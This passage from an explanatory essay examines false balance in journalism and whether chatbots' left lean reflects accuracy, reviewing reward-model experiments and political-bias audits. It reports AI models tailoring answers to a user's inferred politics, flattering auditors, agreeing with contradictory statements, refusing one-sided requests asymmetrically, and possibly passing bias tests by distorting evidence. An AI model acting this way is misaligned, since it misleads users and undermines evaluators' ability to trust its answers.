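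Britain may have seen the same effect on a larger scale. In *Written Evidence (CVX0016)*, the psychologist van der Linden told Parliament that about half of the public had thought there was equal evidence on both sides. Vaccination fell from 92% in 1995 to 80% in 2003. Van der Linden acknowledges that this doesn't prove the coverage caused the fall. Even if it did, balance may not be to blame, since frightening stories about a vaccine could put parents off however fairly reporters treated the other side.

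*The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* argues that a reported disagreement is itself evidence about a question, and may be the only evidence a non-expert has. Readers can therefore draw the wrong conclusion without being careless. If a respected broadcaster invites two people to debate whether a vaccine is safe, the audience can reasonably infer that the question is open, and the mistake is the broadcaster's for holding the debate.

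### Can a statement of the evidence repair the damage?

The usual remedy is to report the weight of evidence, so that a journalist who quotes a dissenter also says where most experts stand.

Imundo (2021) and the psychologist David Rapp tested the effect of giving two sides equal weight in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. This happened whether or not the contrarian was an expert. A statement emphasising the broader consensus reduced the weight participants gave to the contrarian, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies on audience* (2016) reports an earlier experiment, which also found that such statements can reduce the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

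A sentence about the consensus may not solve the problem. Koehler's participants underestimated the agreement even with exact figures in front of them. *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?* (2026) reports the same effect on a new topic. Its 307 participants learned that nearly 90% of experts consider body language an unreliable sign of lying, but adding three comments from each side still lowered the agreement they perceived.

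So stating the weight of evidence helps, but quoting a dissenter on a settled question probably still does some harm, even when the journalist does everything else right. Quoting them can be justified if the dissenter is a president or if the false claim is already widespread, since readers will want to know what is wrong with it.

### How the BBC and Wikipedia assign weight

The BBC's guidelines require "due" impartiality, meaning impartiality appropriate to the subject, so it can treat an election and a question of physics differently. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then its governing body, published a review which found that some of the BBC's science coverage gave too much weight to marginal opinions. In a 2014 follow-up, which Koehler quotes, the Trust told the broadcaster to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and make it clear to audiences. The BBC also trained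 staff on false balance, teaching them that impartiality isn't just a matter of including a wide range of views, PsyPost reported.

The guidance proved hard to follow. In the summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on whether climate change is real, and one of the speakers was a campaigner who denied it. The station invited a Green Party campaigner to oppose him, who refused to take part, and it went ahead with someone else. A few weeks later, the BBC told its journalists in a briefing that they didn't need to include outright deniers to be impartial.

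The BBC has found party politics harder to report than climate science. In the 2019 election campaign, the Conservatives claimed to be building 40 new hospitals. The BBC's fact-checking service concluded that they weren't. But the BBC's main evening television news reported the prime minister's claim and the Labour leader's rebuttal without telling viewers what the fact-checkers had found. It is much easier to establish how many hospitals are under construction than what causes global warming. The BBC was probably more cautious because a correction would have hurt one party in the middle of a campaign.

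Wikipedia has a more precise rule, called due weight. An article should represent all significant views published by reliable sources, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. A view's popularity among the public or Wikipedia editors isn't supposed to count. This avoids the ambiguity of the word "support" in OpenAI's instructions.

The rule also depends on the subject of the article. The article on the Earth doesn't need to treat the flat-Earth theory as a serious alternative, but a separate article can explain in detail what the theory's supporters believe, as long as it makes clear that they are wrong. Readers can therefore learn about a fringe view without thinking that scientists take it seriously.

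Wikipedia addresses the question of who decides by making the decision public. Anyone can read the sources, see who changed a sentence and argue with them on a discussion page. This doesn't guarantee neutrality, because a proportional rule can be only as fair as the list of sources it counts, and the volunteers still have to agree on which sources are reliable. They treat Fox News as generally unreliable on politics. Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site, has accused it of abandoning neutrality and favouring the left.

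### Can the charge of false balance silence a real dispute?

Critics of the 2004 climate study thought its argument would give journalists a reason to exclude people. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "a case for censorship" in *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, its response to the study. The institute had an interest in the matter, since Boykoff and Boykoff had named it among the lobby groups influencing the US government's position, but that doesn't make its criticism wrong.

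Pielke argues in *Climate journalism is broken* that treating balance as bias drove certain voices out of the established media and left climate reporting with hardly any differences of opinion. One of his examples is a 2021 paper that called that summer's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest virtually impossible without climate change. It attracted eight times as much coverage as the most-covered peer-reviewed climate paper of 2020, although no journal had yet reviewed it. His example is weakened by the fact that the paper later passed peer review.

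His general complaint has some force, and the follow-up study can't rule it out, because McAllister and colleagues coded only what articles reported about the causes of climate change. An article that got the cause right but wildly exaggerated how fast the sea will rise would have counted as accurate, so newspapers could have replaced one distortion with another without lowering their score.

Anyone who calls coverage falsely balanced also assumes that they have judged the evidence correctly. In 2020, journalists who dismissed a laboratory accident as the origin of COVID-19 thought they were avoiding false balance. They were wrong to dismiss it, and doing so discouraged people from looking for evidence that might have corrected the mistake. False balance at least allows the side judged to be wrong to keep arguing its case.

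This is a good reason to be careful with the charge, but it doesn't justify equal treatment as a general rule. Editors who practise balance also judge evidence, but they do it earlier, when they decide which disputes are serious enough to need two sides and who may speak for each. No newspaper quotes someone who thinks the Moon landings were fake each time it mentions Neil Armstrong. An editor who gives a climate sceptic half of an article has also judged the evidence, but less openly than one who writes that most scientists disagree.

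Journalists learn more by asking what evidence a consensus is based on, and exactly which claim it supports, than by counting experts. The case for human-caused warming comes from decades of measurements by many separate research groups. The apparent consensus against a laboratory leak in February 2020 came largely from a statement by 27 scientists, made before anyone could have investigated properly. A journalist who checked what the experts were relying on would have seen the difference. The exact claim matters because people easily mistake agreement on one point for agreement on related ones. Nearly all of the economists in Koehler's table thought that a carbon tax was cheaper than fuel-economy rules, but a voter who accepts that can still oppose both.

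### Where a chatbot differs from a newspaper

AI developers have the same reasons to like balance as newspaper owners had. They want customers from every party, fear accusations of bias, and find it easier to check that an answer mentions both sides than that it is true. Like newspaper readers, chatbot users can reasonably infer that a view is credible if it is given equal space. None of the experiments above used a chatbot, but most used short written texts similar to a chatbot's answers, so chatbots probably have the same effect.

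The argument from lack of time applies less well to AI models. A reporter on deadline may have no way of checking a claim about rent control. A model with a search tool can find the DIW review of 60 studies in seconds and report that controlled housing usually deteriorated, so lack of time doesn't justify giving two sides equal weight on that question. Researchers haven't established the cause of the recent fall in crime, so on that question the model is in the same position as the reporter and should present the competing explanations.

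A chatbot user who reads that experts disagree can also ask how many are on each side and what their evidence is, which a newspaper reader can't do. This makes a short first answer less risky, but it doesn't remove the risk. A user who already thinks the experts are evenly divided has little reason to ask, and Koehler's participants misjudged how much the experts agreed even when they were shown the numbers.

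Canadians who distrust the Toronto Star can read the National Post, and each paper has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. But a popular chatbot serves voters of every party, and only a few companies make the leading models. Fairness matters more for a chatbot than for a newspaper because many people would have no trusted alternative if half the country stopped trusting it. Accuracy also matters more, because a false balance would reach voters of every party.

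The most important difference between a chatbot and a newspaper is that a chatbot answers one person at a time and can word its answer to suit that person. Democrats and Republicans can both read the same newspaper article and complain about it. A chatbot could tell a conservative that the effect of immigration on local crime is disputed and tell a liberal that the question is settled. Both might think the model was fair, and neither would see what it had told the other.

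## Does accuracy explain why chatbots lean left?

Most popular chatbots lean left in political tests. When the Washington Post put political questions to six leading models in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Defenders of these models sometimes say that the facts lean left, so an accurate model will too. If they are right, removing the lean would make a model less accurate. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, goes further and argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left.

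Hagendorff argues that an honest model will repeat facts that favour the left. He also argues that a harmless model will prioritise fairness and preventing harm, which he associates with the left, and that this would move it leftward even if it never stated a fact. Only the first claim is about accuracy. The second is open to dispute, because conservatives also want to prevent harm, for example to victims of crime, but often disagree with liberals about which harms matter most.

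Accuracy can't explain a lean on questions that have no correct answer. GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy, which is partly a judgement about what the wealthy owe everyone else. "Most political questions don't have that feature, where we know what's true," a researcher named Hall told the Post, in an article that Jewish World Review reprinted as *AI politically biased*. The leading models also differ far more in how they answer than in what facts they can access. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post's questions.

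### Training models to prefer true statements

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) started this debate with an experiment that tried to isolate the effect of training models to be truthful. Earlier research had found that models moved left during fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model how to respond. But fine-tuning usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so nobody knew which of them caused the shift.

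They studied reward models, which score candidate answers so that developers can train a language model toward the higher-scoring ones. They began with three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. All three gave left-leaning political statements higher scores on average. This didn't say much about truth, because people also prefer answers for their tone, helpfulness or politics. So the researchers trained new reward models on true and false statements alone, using four datasets:

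- FEVER, which has claims about people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia;
- SciQ, which has science questions;
- TruthfulQA, which has questions designed to draw out false answers;
- 4,000 simple true and false statements that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study.

The starting point was Pythia, a family of open language models that have learned to predict text but have had no fine-tuning. Fulay and colleagues used three sizes, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. They showed each model pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and trained it to score the correct one higher. The standard method converts the two scores, $r_{\text{true}}$ and $r_{\text{false}}$, into a probability that the correct answer is the better one:

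$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{false}})}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a two-point lead for the correct answer gives about 0.88. Training raises this probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a high score doesn't mean the model estimates that a statement is probably true.

The researchers then had these models score political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the statements in 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. The models covered 12 combinations of three sizes and four datasets, and the researchers had trained each combination five times on different portions of the data. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, usually by a wider margin in the larger models.

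The left's lead varied a lot by topic, and on some topics the right was ahead. The table below adds the study's general left–right difference to its adjustment for each topic. A positive number means the right-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Right's average lead in score |
|---|---|
| Death penalty | +0.151 |
| Taxation | +0.031 |
| Climate change | −0.066 |
| Immigration | −0.101 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 |
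| Labour unions | −0.232 |

This pattern fits poorly with the idea that the models favoured whichever side was factually right. The left has its clearest factual advantage on climate change, since nearly all the evidence shows that humans are warming the planet. But the left's lead on labour unions was more than three times as large as its lead on climate change, and much of the argument about unions is about how to divide power between workers and employers. Climate change was the left's best topic only in the three reward models trained on human preferences.

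### Why the experiment doesn't show that the facts lean left

Fulay and colleagues removed political examples from the datasets before training, so these examples can't explain the result. They found them by searching with a list of keywords and reading the matches. About 2% of TruthfulQA was political, and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. The correct answer to one SciQ question, for example, was that human actions were the main cause of recent global warming.

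Writing style was another possible explanation. If false statements in the training data often contained words such as "not", and right-leaning statements did too, a model could have scored right-leaning statements lower because of their wording. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that learned only from sequences of up to three words. It also leaned left on the statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain the results for that dataset. For the other three datasets, the simple model showed no clear relationship to the results. A simple difference in wording is therefore unlikely to explain those results, but subtler differences, such as how confident or formal a statement sounds, still could.

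The main limit is that many of the political statements are about policy or values, so they are neither true nor false. One pair contrasts a woman's right to choose an abortion with the view that abortion takes a human life and should be illegal. No dataset of science questions could show which is correct. Other pairs contain factual claims that could both be true. In one, the left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the other is that subsidies distort the market. The experiment therefore shows that reward models trained on facts tend to score left-leaning statements higher, but it does not show that those statements are more often true.

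The pairs may also have been uneven. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides, and a model that leans left might write weaker versions of conservative views. Fulay and colleagues had a second model, Gemma, label the statements. It gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. Gemma could have been worse at recognizing conservative views, or GPT-3.5 worse at expressing them.

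Fulay and colleagues did not settle where the lean comes from, or whether training for truth produces more political bias than training for something else. A useful test would be to train the same Pythia models to prefer the false answers. If learning to prefer the truth moves a model left, models trained on the false answers should favour the right. If they still favoured the left, the lean probably came from the text Pythia was originally trained on.

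### Preferences inherited from earlier training

There is now good evidence that reward models can inherit preferences in this way. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, each built from a version of Meta's language model Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

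Reward models built from Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built from Gemma did so for words about love and relationships. In one comparison, a single developer had trained one of each on the same human preference data, yet the Llama version's top answer was "Freedom" and the Gemma version's was "Love". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models, including versions that had only gone through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

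The researchers also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers or more. Other researchers had trained another group of reward models by a different method, and those still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

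The 4,000 statements in Fulay and colleagues' generated dataset make only about 2,000 pairs. If political leanings are as durable as a preference for "Love" or "Freedom", that is far too little training to remove whatever lean Pythia started with. Larger models may also have leaned further left because they absorbed a preference more thoroughly, rather than because they knew more. In Christian and colleagues' comparisons, the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with model size too, although neither answer is more accurate. Either explanation could account for the finding in *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) that larger models agreed more with left-leaning German parties.

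Christian and colleagues didn't measure political lean, though, and neither love nor freedom is a value of only one party. Their experiments show how a political lean could pass from a language model to a reward model, but not that this happened with Pythia.

The text that models learn from seems to contain more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one across several open datasets. In the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia, 4.46% of documents leaned left and 1.75% leaned right. The imbalance was greater in the data used for later training. In one such dataset, 2.27% of documents leaned left and 0.36% leaned right, a ratio of about six to one.

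These ratios don't show whether the lean is accurate, because two explanations would produce the same mix of documents. Left-leaning documents could be more common because people on the left write more of what ends up in training data, or because writers who follow the evidence often reach conclusions that a classifier labels as left-leaning.

A different measure shows a less clear left-right pattern. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well models could predict the wording of party manifestos. They ranked five families of parties in ten languages and converted the ranks to a score from 0 to 4, where an even-handed model would give each family a 2. For the largest model they tested, before fine-tuning, social democrats scored 3.3, conservatives 2.4, parties further left 2.1, liberals 1.8 and nationalists 0.4. Fine-tuning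 made little difference.

The model was most familiar with centre-left language, but it predicted conservative manifestos better than socialist ones. That looks more like unfamiliarity with nationalist parties than a general lean to the left. A model can also predict a manifesto well without favouring its views, and the earlier research that prompted Fulay and colleagues' experiment had found that before fine-tuning, models leaned somewhat to the right. Pretraining and fine-tuning probably both contribute to the lean that users see, but nobody has measured well how much each contributes.

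### Answers that change with the user or the language

US homicides fell in 2025, and that fact is the same for every user and in every language. If a model's political lean changes with the user or the language of the question, accuracy can't explain that change.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes a test of six models. When the researchers presented the user as a conservative Republican, every model's answers moved right, by between 0.060 and 0.092 on the study's scale. When they presented the user as a progressive, the answers moved left by at most 0.017. The models probably already treated an unidentified user as someone who would prefer a Democratic answer, so telling them that the user was progressive made little difference.

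The models that leaned furthest left moved right the most. If they had a fixed left-wing ideology, they should have been the hardest to move. Six models are too few for much confidence in that correlation, but the experiment suggests that some of the measured lean comes from answers tailored to please the sort of person who tests chatbots for political bias.

The language of the prompt also affects some models' answers. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models the same questions about Swiss politics in several languages. GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers 98% of the time, but a model from the French company Mistral did so only 50% of the time. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared prompts in 16 languages and found that no language always moved a model in the same direction. The difference between Portuguese and Chinese, the most divergent pair, narrowed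 or reversed on some topics.

Some variation of this kind is reasonable. If a user writes in Danish, a model might assume that a question about immigrants and prison is about Denmark, where the correct answer differs from the American one. This doesn't justify variation in the answers to Barmettler's questions, which were about Switzerland in every language.

### Are arguments for the right less accurate?

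Better evidence for the accuracy explanation comes from experiments on whether chatbots can persuade voters, which Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around their 2025 elections. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the models had the same instructions to stay factual whichever side they argued for.

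The researchers then checked thousands of the models' statements. An AI model rated each one's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the team compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople. Most statements were accurate. But Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that models made substantially more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, in every country and with every model. Errors included crediting economic figures to the wrong administration and praising a candidate's consistency on an issue on which the candidate had changed sides.

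One explanation is that the models repeated what each side's supporters say. In the 2019 panel of viral news, false claims favoured the right much more often than true ones did. If campaign arguments follow the same pattern, a model trained on them would have fewer true points to repeat for the right. An accurate chatbot that isn't arguing for either side would leave out the false points, and could look left-leaning as a result.

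Vargiu and Nai suggest instead that the experiments exposed imbalances in the models' knowledge. A model trained on fewer good conservative arguments may invent weak ones when it has to argue for a conservative candidate. Its everyday answers would then be slanted, because they would understate the conservative case. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving each model a well-sourced brief for its candidate. If the gap in accuracy disappeared, the imbalance in knowledge would be the more likely cause.

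*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) complicates the idea that models know less about the right. The researchers asked models factual questions about German parties, including some questions that contained false information. They found no false beliefs about the two right-leaning parties, the CDU/CSU and the AfD, but some about the left-leaning ones. But GPT, OpenAI's model, was unusually likely to reject claims about the far-right AfD, even when it knew little about the subject. This helps when the claims are false but would cause errors when they are true.

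The persuasion experiments also differ from ordinary use, because most people who ask a chatbot about politics don't tell it to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a companion study in *Science*, used language models and professional fact-checkers to evaluate 466,769 claims and found that making models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The gap between left and right could be smaller when a model is only answering a question.

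### Chatbots that lean and are wrong

The accuracy explanation assumes that chatbots are mostly accurate about politics. In May 2026, Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, published a test in which it asked four chatbots 3,136 questions on news, politics and everyday subjects and graded 12,542 answers. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections, and nearly 52% of Grok's, contained at least one factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

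Accuracy can't explain a lean in a wrong answer. For example, in a comparison of childcare costs, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all made mistakes that exaggerated how unusual the United States is, such as overstating American costs or understating foreign ones. Those mistakes help people who want the government to pay for more childcare.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives results for each chatbot across all subjects. It counted almost a quarter of all answers as neutrality failures, meaning they took a side when they shouldn't have.

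| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | Left, about 16 to 1 |
| Gemini | 25% | Left, 5 to 1 |
| Claude | 41% | Left, 13 to 1 |
| Grok | 43% | Right, 4 to 1 |

These figures show no obvious link between accuracy and political direction. ChatGPT made the fewest errors and its failures were the most lopsided toward the left, which fits the accuracy explanation. But Claude and Grok made errors about equally often and leaned in opposite directions, and Claude was much less accurate than Gemini, yet its failures were more lopsided. With only four chatbots, a weak link could easily go unnoticed.

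Forum AI scored accuracy and neutrality separately, so its results don't show how often the errors favoured the left. Many errors favoured neither side, such as a share price that was wrong by a few dollars. ChatGPT could also have made few errors and still been slanted in which facts it mentioned. David Rand, a senior author on both persuasion studies, told The Good Men Project that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

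One pair of questions suggests that a tendency to agree with the user also played a part. Forum AI asked about the statement that voter ID laws protect democracy, then about the statement that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both. Grok took the conservative position both times, while Claude and Gemini discussed each statement without endorsing it.

The 36% figure is the share of answers with at least one error, so a long answer with one wrong date counts as much as a short answer that is wrong throughout. AI judges graded the answers. They agreed with the consensus of Forum AI's bipartisan experts 86% of the time, so a fair number of grades may be wrong. Anthropic responded that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

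Other tests with easier or narrower questions have found far fewer errors. States United's *AI and Elections* tested practical questions from voters and found that error rates fell from 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in late 2025 to zero for both in early 2026. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, many of the six chatbots scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions about that day's news. Chatbots are evidently much more reliable when a question has one short answer than when they must combine many facts about a campaign.

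### Tests that ask only about facts

The most direct way to test the accuracy explanation is to leave out questions of value and see whether chatbots' mistakes on the remaining questions favour a side. Researchers can't always agree on which questions are about values. For *PLURAL* (2026), a project on human values, two researchers sorted 59 groups of survey questions by whether they concerned values, perceptions of the world or more basic personal beliefs, and agreed on 79.7% of the groups.

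Just Facts, a research group, avoided most of this difficulty by writing questions with specific numerical or yes-or-no answers. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) reports how ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude did on 100 of them. Just Facts designed each question to elicit a falsehood that one side tends to spread. One question was whether the US spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as Trump has falsely claimed. Another was whether government funding per college student has fallen since 2000, adjusted for inflation. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders have said it has, but Just Facts counts federal money as well and finds that it has risen.

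| Chatbot | Correct when the right's falsehood was the trap | Correct when the left's falsehood was the trap |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

If accuracy fully explained why the first three chatbots lean left, their mistakes should have been split about evenly between the sides. Instead, these chatbots were more likely to accept a falsehood from the left, though only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers imply that 67 questions tested falsehoods from the left and only 33 tested falsehoods from the right. A single answer about a falsehood from the right therefore changed a chatbot's error rate for that side by three percentage points.

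Just Facts also wrote the questions and the answer key, and the questions about the left's falsehoods may have been harder. The answer to the college funding question depends on which spending to count, as many of the disputes over answer keys do. Different questions might have removed the gap, as with the 2010 economics quiz.

Another experiment gives the accuracy explanation some support. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes two chatbots that checked headlines, one using only left-leaning websites and the other only right-leaning ones. The chatbot using left-leaning sites judged 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, compared with 80% to 86% for the other. Their results on false headlines were closer. A developer who chose sources purely for accuracy on the headlines tested would have picked left-leaning ones, though the advantage was only a few percentage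 points.

The economics test by Lee and colleagues comes closest to measuring how much of a model's political lean could be explained by accuracy. The models' answers leaned only slightly further toward intervention than the published findings did, although the models made more mistakes on pro-market findings. The same comparison can't be made for abortion or for how much the rich should pay in tax, because there is no published finding for a model to match.

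## What do current tests of political bias count as bias?

Developers and researchers usually test for political bias by comparing a model's answers with each other, checking them against a set of rules, or asking readers what they think of them. They rarely check whether the answers are true, which makes sense for questions of value. But the same tests also include questions that evidence can settle, and a model can score worse on those for answering correctly.

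A model that always follows the evidence will say that immigration generally doesn't raise local crime. Its score for that answer depends on the test.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of even-handedness, which means giving requests from opposing sides the same quality of help. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics in American politics, with each pair containing the same kind of request written from opposing positions. These include requests for a persuasive essay, a funny story, the research behind a position, and an evaluation of the evidence.

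Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two answers and rates the first as better, the second as better, or both as similarly helpful. Only "similarly helpful" counts as even-handed. The rating depends on whether the answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail.

In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 35% of its answers. A model can therefore score well on even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays, which is reasonable if that is what users asked for.

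Claude's scores have since risen a little. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026 Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site also ran 36 prompt pairs of its own. A judge from outside Anthropic rated two of these Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them, which is consistent with either 95% or 99%.

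The accurate model should have no trouble with a pair of prompts asking for essays for and against abortion rights. It would have more trouble if one prompt asked what research supports the view that immigration raises local crime and the other asked what research supports the opposite view, because an honest answer to the second would contain much more evidence. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the test, lists evidence among the things the grader compares, so the grader would have a reason to call the second answer better and fail the pair. The model could pass by exaggerating the weak case or leaving out part of the strong one.

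The criteria for explanations and analysis also include accuracy, though, so a careful grader might decide that both answers summarised unequal evidence equally well. The listed criteria don't specify which consideration should take priority.

If one pair in ten had one-sided evidence and the grader failed the accurate model on all of those pairs, the model could score at most 90%, lower than four of the six models in the 2025 comparison. A model that scores 99% on 1,350 pairs fails only 13 or 14. Perhaps very few pairs have one-sided evidence, or the grader makes allowances for it, or the model makes unequal evidence look equal. The score would be the same in each case, but Anthropic has published the prompts, so other researchers could sort them to find out which explanation is right.

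Results also depend on which model grades the answers. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human raters in a similar exercise. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Sonnet 4.5 failed it for lack of substance.

*Clash of Languages* used Anthropic's procedure on 11 models and found larger differences. Three AI judges graded the same answers, and the share each called even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That range is wider than the gap between first and fifth place in Anthropic's comparison.

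The judges agreed more about which topics had problems. The main judge rated 60% to 75% of pairs on gender, immigration and climate change as even-handed, compared with more than 82% on each of the other 11 topics. When the two answers were unequal, the one arguing for the topic's listed position was better 11.5 times as often as the one arguing against it. For climate change, that position was support for environmental policies.

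Accuracy might explain part of the gap on climate, since opponents of climate policies can't accurately deny that humans are warming the planet, though they can still make an honest case about costs. It is much harder to see how the evidence alone could produce such a gap on gender policies. The models also refused requests to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as requests to argue for one, and a refusal doesn't correct any factual error.

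### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI tests single answers. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal version through a neutral one to a charged conservative version. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, after looking for five kinds of bias:

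- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond disagreeing about facts.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the political stance in the prompt.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasizing one perspective or omitting others where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", unless the user asked for one side.
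- **Political refusals:** declining to answer without a valid reason.

The older models did worst, scoring up to 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. Most of the bias appeared in answers to charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts affected the models more than charged conservative ones did.

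As written, this test is less likely to count accurate answers as bias. A model that corrects a false claim isn't invalidating the user, because the definition exempts factual disagreement. The model also doesn't have to give equal space to the idea that immigration raises local crime, provided the grader thinks the question has only one legitimate answer. If the grader thinks there are several, it will penalize the same reply for asymmetric coverage.

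So the grader has to decide which questions are open before it can score an answer. OpenAI's definition leaves unclear whether a viewpoint is legitimate because evidence supports it or because many people hold it, and the company's written rules have the same ambiguity.

The grader's judgement is also unlikely to be independent, because OpenAI used one of its own models to grade its other models. Suppose the grader and the model being graded had both learned in 2020 that fact-checkers had debunked the laboratory-leak hypothesis. The model being graded would have called the hypothesis false, and the grader would not have marked that answer as one-sided. Shared errors like this lower the bias score when they should raise it.

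Factual error isn't one of the five kinds of bias either. A model could overstate the cost of a conservative policy and show none of the five, as long as it kept a calm tone and represented both sides. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search, so the test doesn't cover slant in a model's choice of sources.

OpenAI estimated separately that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were about politics, the estimate would allow up to 1% of political responses to be biased.

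In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall (2025), a political economist at Stanford, objects to companies using their own models as judges. He argues that a biased model may not recognize its own bias, and that the public won't trust a company that grades itself. He and his colleagues also found that AI judges often disagreed with ordinary Americans about which answers were slanted. A model and its judge could indeed miss the same bias, as the laboratory-leak example suggests. But an independent judge also needs to know the facts, and members of the public often don't.

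### Asking users which answers look slanted

Hall, Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth let the public decide what counted as bias. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed pairs of answers to more than 10,000 Americans, who judged whether one, both or neither was biased, and in which direction (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

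On 18 of the 30 questions, participants thought nearly all of the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven companies. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports an average slant of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3 and −0.02 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where a negative number means toward the Democrats. OpenAI's model leaned that way on 27 topics. Google's leaned toward Democrats on six, toward Republicans on three and neither way on 21.

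A correct answer can get a bad score in this test if enough readers dislike or disbelieve it. In 2024, Republicans were much more likely to believe that crime was rising than they were in 2025. If a model had correctly stated in both years that violent crime was falling, more Republicans would probably have found the statement slanted in 2024. Its slant score would have changed even though its accuracy hadn't. Hall acknowledges that users may not perceive a factually correct answer as neutral.

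This probably isn't the main reason for the study's results. Most of the questions asked what the country should do, and on many of them people can agree about the facts and still disagree. Asked whether to keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolishing it "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A well-informed reader could find that one-sided. And if participants had only been reacting to unwelcome truths, Democrats should have seen much less slant toward their own side than they did.

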